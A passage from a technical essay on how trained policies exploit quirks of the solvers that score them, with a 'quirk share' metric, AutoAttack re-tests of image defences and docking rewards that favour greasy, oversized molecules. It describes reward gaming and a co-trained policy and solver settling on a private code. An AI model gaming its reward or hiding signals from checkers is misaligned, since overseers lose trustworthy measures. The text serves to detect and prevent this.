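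This comparison gives a working definition. A policy has learned a solver quirk to the extent that its gain vanishes when a better or different solver attempts the same inner problem. Let $V_A(\pi)$ be the average reward of policy $\pi$'s samples when solver $A$ scores them. If $A$ is the training solver, $B$ is its replacement, and $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the policy before and after training, then

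$$\text{quirk share}=1-\frac{V_B(\pi_1)-V_B(\pi_0)}{V_A(\pi_1)-V_A(\pi_0)}$$

The share is 0 if the whole gain carries over and 1 if none of it does, as with the verifier. It exceeds 1 if training made the policy worse under $B$. In the run with catastrophic overfitting described earlier, accuracy rose by 43 points under the one-step attack and fell by 26 under a ten-step attack, which gives a share of 1.6.

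Developers need to rescore both the trained and untrained policies with a stronger tester. That tester will also find more bugs in the untrained policy's programs, so a low score after training doesn't by itself show what training changed.

### Hard cases for the definition

Many policies improve under both solvers. If a policy gains 20 points with the training solver and 12 with another, the quirk share is 40% (8 of the 20 points), but that doesn't mean 40% of its samples exploit the solver. The second solver might make more random errors, which shrink the measured differences between policies. Running both solvers on samples with known answers helps rule this out.

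A stronger solver can also have the same blind spot as the weak one. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) tested Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence for image classifiers. The defended network classified 76% of images correctly under a one-step attack, 73.5% under a 25-step attack and 73% under an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients. The stronger solver and the gradient-free one therefore gave nearly the same result as the weak one, but accuracy was only 39% under AutoAttack, the set of four attacks mentioned earlier. A quirk share near 0 means only that this replacement solver exposed no quirk.

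A very strong solver can cause the opposite mistake by hiding real progress. In the earlier example of a tester that draws 100 random inputs, one change to the program fixed half its failures, and another moved the failures to inputs the tester rarely draws. The table shows how much each change raises the chance of passing under three testers.

| Change to the program | Training tester, 100 draws | Same tester, 3,000 draws | 100 draws from users' inputs |
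|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the failures fixed | 24 points | 0 points | 24 points |
| Failures moved | 54 points | 5 points | 0 points |

With 3,000 draws, the half-fixed program almost never passes, so its whole gain looks like a quirk. The program with hidden bugs keeps a little of its gain. The tester that draws from users' inputs does no more work than the original but separates the two changes perfectly. When the property is all or nothing and the policy is still far from it, a different solver of similar strength can be more informative than a much stronger one.

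Some properties are defined only relative to a solver. If the goal is to write notes that one particular student can learn from, replacing the student changes the inner problem, so a smaller gain isn't evidence that the policy learned the student's quirks. Developers can still test the policy by changing whatever the goal doesn't specify, such as the random seed. The advantage of SEAL's trained policy shrank when the student learned from 200 passages together, which is a failure if the notes were meant for large collections but not if they were meant for single passages. Developers have to decide which settings are part of the goal before they see the result, because otherwise they can explain away any loss.

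### The order of checks

Four checks, in order of increasing effort, narrow down where a gain came from.

| Check | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat with new seeds | Lucky scores, and errors tied to one fixed seed | Errors that every seed repeats |
| Raise the solver's budget | Searches that stopped too early | Searches that extra steps don't help |
| Use a held-out solver | Weaknesses of one search method | Weaknesses that both solvers share |
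| Measure the intended property | Specification errors, and any quirks that remain | Problems too rare to appear in a small test |

Developers could skip to the last check, but it would show only that something went wrong. It would not show whether they need a different solver, to address a solver quirk, or a different inner problem, to address a specification error.

Raising the solver's budget is the easiest check to overrate. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran gradient attacks for 1,000 steps with seven fixed step sizes. The loss usually levelled off after a few steps, below the value a better method reached. They conclude that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

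A held-out solver is one that training never used. It should search differently from the training solver, and developers shouldn't use it to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Each such choice favours policies that happen to do well against the held-out solver, so it gradually becomes another training solver.

Testing the solver on problems with known answers can also reveal a faulty search, even without a better one to compare it with. An attack that may change an image without limit can replace the whole picture, so it should always succeed. In Gomes's tests, the unlimited attack still failed on 4% of images against the Adversarial Interpolation defense. Loosening the limit on an attack also shouldn't make it less effective, but one network trained on one-step attacks classified 77% of images correctly at the usual limit and 88.5% at twice that limit.

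During training, the main warning sign is a reward that keeps rising while a direct measure of the target stays flat. To detect this, developers have to measure the target regularly on fresh samples. The measure can also stay flat because it is already close to its maximum or because there are too few samples to show an improvement. With 200 samples and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a real improvement of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. The warning sign is therefore a reason to run the four checks, but it doesn't prove that the policy learned the solver's quirks.

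### AutoAttack and the re-testing of image classifiers

The largest example of re-scoring comes from defences against adversarial images. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because researchers were testing their own defences with attacks that were often too weak or badly tuned. It combines four attacks and needs no tuning for each network:

- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps. At set points it halves them if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and goes back to the best image so far.
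- **APGD-DLR** works the same way but uses a different loss.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- **Square** tries random changes and uses no gradients.

A network gets credit for an image only if all four attacks fail. Each successful attack proves that the network can be fooled on that image, so adding attacks can only bring the measured accuracy closer to the true value.

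The second loss addresses a specific quirk. A classifier computes a score $z_i$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$. For correct class $c$, the gradient of the usual loss is

$$\nabla_y L=(p_c-1)\nabla_y z_c+\sum_{i\ne c}p_i\nabla_y z_i$$

If a network multiplies all its scores by a large number, every decision stays the same, but $p_c$ gets so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, however many steps it takes. APGD-DLR avoids this by using a ratio:

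$$\text{DLR}=-\frac{z_c-\max_{i\neq c}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged. On one network with this problem, accuracy was 79.7% under APGD-CE and 41.2% under AutoAttack's version of APGD-DLR, which targets one wrong class at a time.

Croce and Hein re-tested 58 networks from 35 papers. Of these, 49 were deterministic, meaning that they always gave the same answer to the same image. All but one of the 49 scored below the accuracy reported in the original paper, 13 by more than 10 points and 8 by more than 30. The largest drop was from 64.25% to 0%. The one exception differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluation used an attack that took far more computation, with 180 restarts. The other nine networks included some randomness, and all nine scored lower than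 reported, seven by more than 10 points.

The table shows the accuracy of four of the networks on CIFAR-10 under each attack.

| Network | Reported | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| B | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| C | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Trained against PGD | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |

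Each of the first three networks makes at least one attack nearly useless, but not the same one. Under FAB, network C's accuracy stayed at 79.3%, the same as on unaltered images. A single held-out solver could therefore have given a badly wrong result for any of the three. The network trained against PGD lost only 3 points, and several defences reported to beat it turned out to be much weaker.

These drops show how far a weak solver can overestimate a property, even when researchers are trying to evaluate it properly. They don't measure how much training exploited a solver, because some defences weaken gradients by design and the original accuracies came from tests the authors chose, not from training rewards.

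AutoAttack can miss errors as well, and most networks have no proven limit on how many. An exception is a classifier of handwritten digits whose developers proved that it classifies at least 93.32% of images correctly under any attack. Under AutoAttack, it classified 93.96% correctly, so AutoAttack missed errors on at most 0.64% of images.

By 2022 this kind of re-testing had become routine. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the RobustBench leaderboard covered more than 120 defended models and listed both their accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy anyone had demonstrated. The second figure matters because developers now know which four attacks AutoAttack will run on their networks. The 2026 studies of one-step training by Pan and by Pan and Yao still use AutoAttack as their final test.

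### Molecules that dock too well

A drug usually works by binding to a protein, so many researchers train models to generate molecules that should bind to a chosen one. The reward comes from docking, in which a program tries many positions and shapes of the molecule inside a pocket of the protein and returns the score of the best fit. Each molecule is a sample, and $y$ is its pose, meaning its position and shape. Cieplinski, Danel and colleagues (2020), in *We Should At Least Be Able To Design Molecules That Dock Well*, give the formula that one popular program, SMINA, minimizes:

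$$f(x,y)=-0.036\,G_1-0.005\,G_2+0.840\,R-0.035\,H-0.587\,B$$

$G_1$ and $G_2$ are large when atoms of the molecule and the protein are at favourable distances. $R$ is large when atoms overlap, $H$ measures contact between greasy parts, and $B$ measures hydrogen bonds. A lower total means stronger predicted binding.

Optimizing only the docking score produces poor molecules, even when they score well. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (Guo and Schwaller, 2024) used reinforcement learning to do this for one protein. After 10,000 dockings, the best molecules scored about as well as those other methods had found with up to 400,000, but they were heavy, greasy and unlike drugs. *Searching for High-Value Molecules Using Reinforcement Learning and Transformers* (2023) reports chemically trivial molecules with very high scores. In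 *Therapeutics Data Commons* (2021), only 2.3% to 52.7% of the molecules generated after 5,000 dockings passed basic quality filters, depending on the method, and the best score among those that passed was much worse than the best score overall.

The program may fail to find the best pose, or the formula may give good scores to molecules that don't bind well. The reward depends on the search finding a good pose, so missing the best one can only make the reward too low. Search failure therefore can't explain why greasy molecules score too well, and a longer search would, if anything, raise their scores.

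A high docking score can result from a specification error in the scoring formula. *DOCKSTRING* (García-Ortegón, Simm and colleagues, 2021) points out that most docking formulas add up contributions from atoms, so larger molecules have more chances to score well. Greasy molecules fit the greasy pockets of many proteins, which makes them likely to cause side effects. When docking was the only goal, most of the methods tested needed only tens of rounds to beat the best of 260,000 known molecules. Random variation doesn't explain these results, because changing the seed never moved a score by more than 0.1, while scores typically ranged from −4 to −13.

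A good docking score is weak evidence of binding even when no policy has been trained to optimize it. *Rethinking Specificity in SBDD* (2024) found that about 30% of molecules drawn at random from a library scored better than the reference molecules for the target proteins.

### Applying the checks to docking

Simonyan, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026) ran several of these checks in *PMO-Dock*, a benchmark of 25 docking tasks. To test the effect of the search budget, they ran the same generator with a quick search and with one that took about five times as long. With the longer search, the share of molecules that met the target rose from 46% to 55% for one protein and from 47% to 64% for another, and barely changed for a third. The increases fit the expectation that a short search scores good molecules too low. However, the generator produced different molecules under each setting, so the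 comparison doesn't show how much a longer search would change the score of any given molecule.

Simonyan and colleagues also re-scored molecules made with QuickVina, their main docking program, using AutoDock Vina. The correlations between the two programs' scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.97, and they conclude that the generators weren't just exploiting peculiarities of QuickVina. But QuickVina's developers designed it as a faster search for Vina's own scoring formula. Agreement between the two is therefore evidence about the search but almost none about the formula, since a bias in the formula towards large molecules would appear in both sets of scores.

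Re-scoring molecules with a program that uses a different formula is a stronger test. *Hit Expansion via Localized Exploration of Synthesizable Chemical Space* (2026) used Vina to compare a new generator, HELiX, with an older one, then re-scored the 50 best molecules from each with GNINA, a neural network that neither generator was trained against. HELiX still scored higher, with 6.29 versus 5.91 from one starting molecule and 6.23 versus 5.51 from another. The paper presents this as evidence that the improvement is real.

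The evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper doesn't give GNINA scores for the starting molecules, so readers can't calculate how much of either generator's gain carried over to GNINA. The rank correlation between the two programs' scores was below 0.3, although a low correlation is partly expected when every molecule compared already has a high score. GNINA may also favour larger molecules, in which case both scores would share that bias.

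Another check is whether the poses are physically possible. Simonyan and colleagues ran a program called PoseBusters on 1,335 top-scoring molecules, and 55.7% passed every test. For comparison, they docked 308 known ligands (molecules that bind to a protein) with the same procedure, and 77.3% passed. In a different set-up, 517 of the 518 HELiX molecules that could be evaluated passed. The pass rate depends on how researchers prepare the molecules, so the comparison with known ligands is more useful than the 55.7% figure or the HELiX result alone.

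The pass rate was lowest, at 42.9%, in tasks that reward a molecule for binding to one protein and not to another. The reward is the difference between two docking scores. If the program misses a good pose in the second protein, the difference comes out too large, so search failure can create false rewards. In these tasks, Simonyan and colleagues dock each molecule three times with the longer search because scores sometimes differed between runs.

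The direct measurement would be to make the molecules and test them in a laboratory, but none of these comparisons included that. García-Ortegón and colleagues did check docking scores against existing laboratory results, and rated the scores as relatively good at picking out active molecules for 24 of 58 proteins. For a few of those 24, greasiness alone was a slightly better guide.

### Remedies for docking rewards

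The usual remedy is to reward other qualities too. Guo and Schwaller added a standard drug-likeness score from 0 to 1, a score for how simple the molecule is to make, and a search for a chemical route to it from available ingredients. The route search is another inner problem, and a molecule loses its reward if the program finds no route.

| Reward | Average weight | Average drug-likeness | Distinct high scorers found |
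|---|---|---|---|
| Docking only (four earlier methods) | 458–549 | 0.22–0.45 | not reported |
| Docking and route | 408–442 | 0.36–0.52 | 24–49 |
| Docking, route, drug-likeness and simplicity | 368–383 | 0.67–0.79 | 4–7 |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same generator and 1,000 dockings each. Rewarding drug-likeness and simplicity improved both, but the generator found far fewer distinct molecules with good docking scores. These results measure the same qualities the reward does, so they don't show whether the molecules are better drugs.

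In *Hit and Lead Discovery with Explorative RL and Fragment-based Molecule Generation*, Yang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) instead restrict the generator to fragments that chemists consider acceptable, joined only at approved points. They argue that a drug-likeness reward can't reliably prevent bad structures, since one misplaced atom can ruin a molecule. But a molecule made of acceptable fragments can still be too large. HELiX also builds only from known ingredients and reactions, and when it optimized a different binding score, its best molecules were heavier and less drug-like than the ones it started from.

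García-Ortegón and colleagues tried a task that rewards binding to one protein and penalizes binding to a similar one. The resulting molecules were smaller and more drug-like than those from their other tasks. They suggest that this is because extra size improves the docking scores for both proteins and so adds little to the reward, but they say that this needs further study.

### Comparing the general defences

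Only a second quality score can correct a specification error. The other common defences change the solver or how its failures count toward the reward, so they help only against the solver's quirks.

Rotating solvers means drawing a different one from a pool for each sample. A policy that exploits one solver's weakness then earns only part of the reward, but that part can still be substantial. Network A in the AutoAttack table would keep an average accuracy of 31% if one of the four attacks were drawn for each image, and 0% if every image had to withstand all four. Requiring a sample to pass every solver is therefore safer, though it multiplies the computation and rejects more good samples if the solvers sometimes report failures that aren't real. For rewards that depend on finding a proof, success by any one prover should be enough. In all these cases the solvers may share a weakness, so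 at least one has to stay out of the pool as a check.

Co-training lets the solver adapt as the policy changes, so RLAC's critic kept finding errors after a fixed critic had begun to miss them. But a co-trained solver can miss errors it never encounters, and it may lose the ability to find old ones once the policy stops making them. Keeping earlier versions of the solver and periodically testing the policy against them would show whether it has gone back to old mistakes. If the policy and solver don't have opposing goals, they can also settle on a private code, as the mask selectors and predictors did.

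Withholding reward when the solver fails works well for proofs, though it steers the policy away from true statements with long proofs. When the reward depends on a tester finding no bug, developers can't withhold it after every unsuccessful search, but they can withhold it when the search broke down, such as when an attack's gradients are all zero. A policy could still get around this if the search appears to run normally but misses a bug.

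The policy can also exploit a second quality score, or trade it against the first. García-Ortegón and colleagues add $10(1-\text{QED})$ to the docking score, where QED measures drug-likeness and lower totals are better. A molecule with a docking score of −15 and a QED of 0.3 gets a total of −8, the same as one with −10 and 0.8, so a low enough docking score makes up for poor drug-likeness. Two of their three tasks still produced ring structures that are unusual in successful drugs. Requiring each score to meet a threshold prevents this trade, as the quality judge for conjectures did by giving zero to overcomplicated statements, but the policy can still exploit faults in the second score. For example, QED's designers based it on approved drugs, so it can give a useful molecule a low score just for being unlike them.
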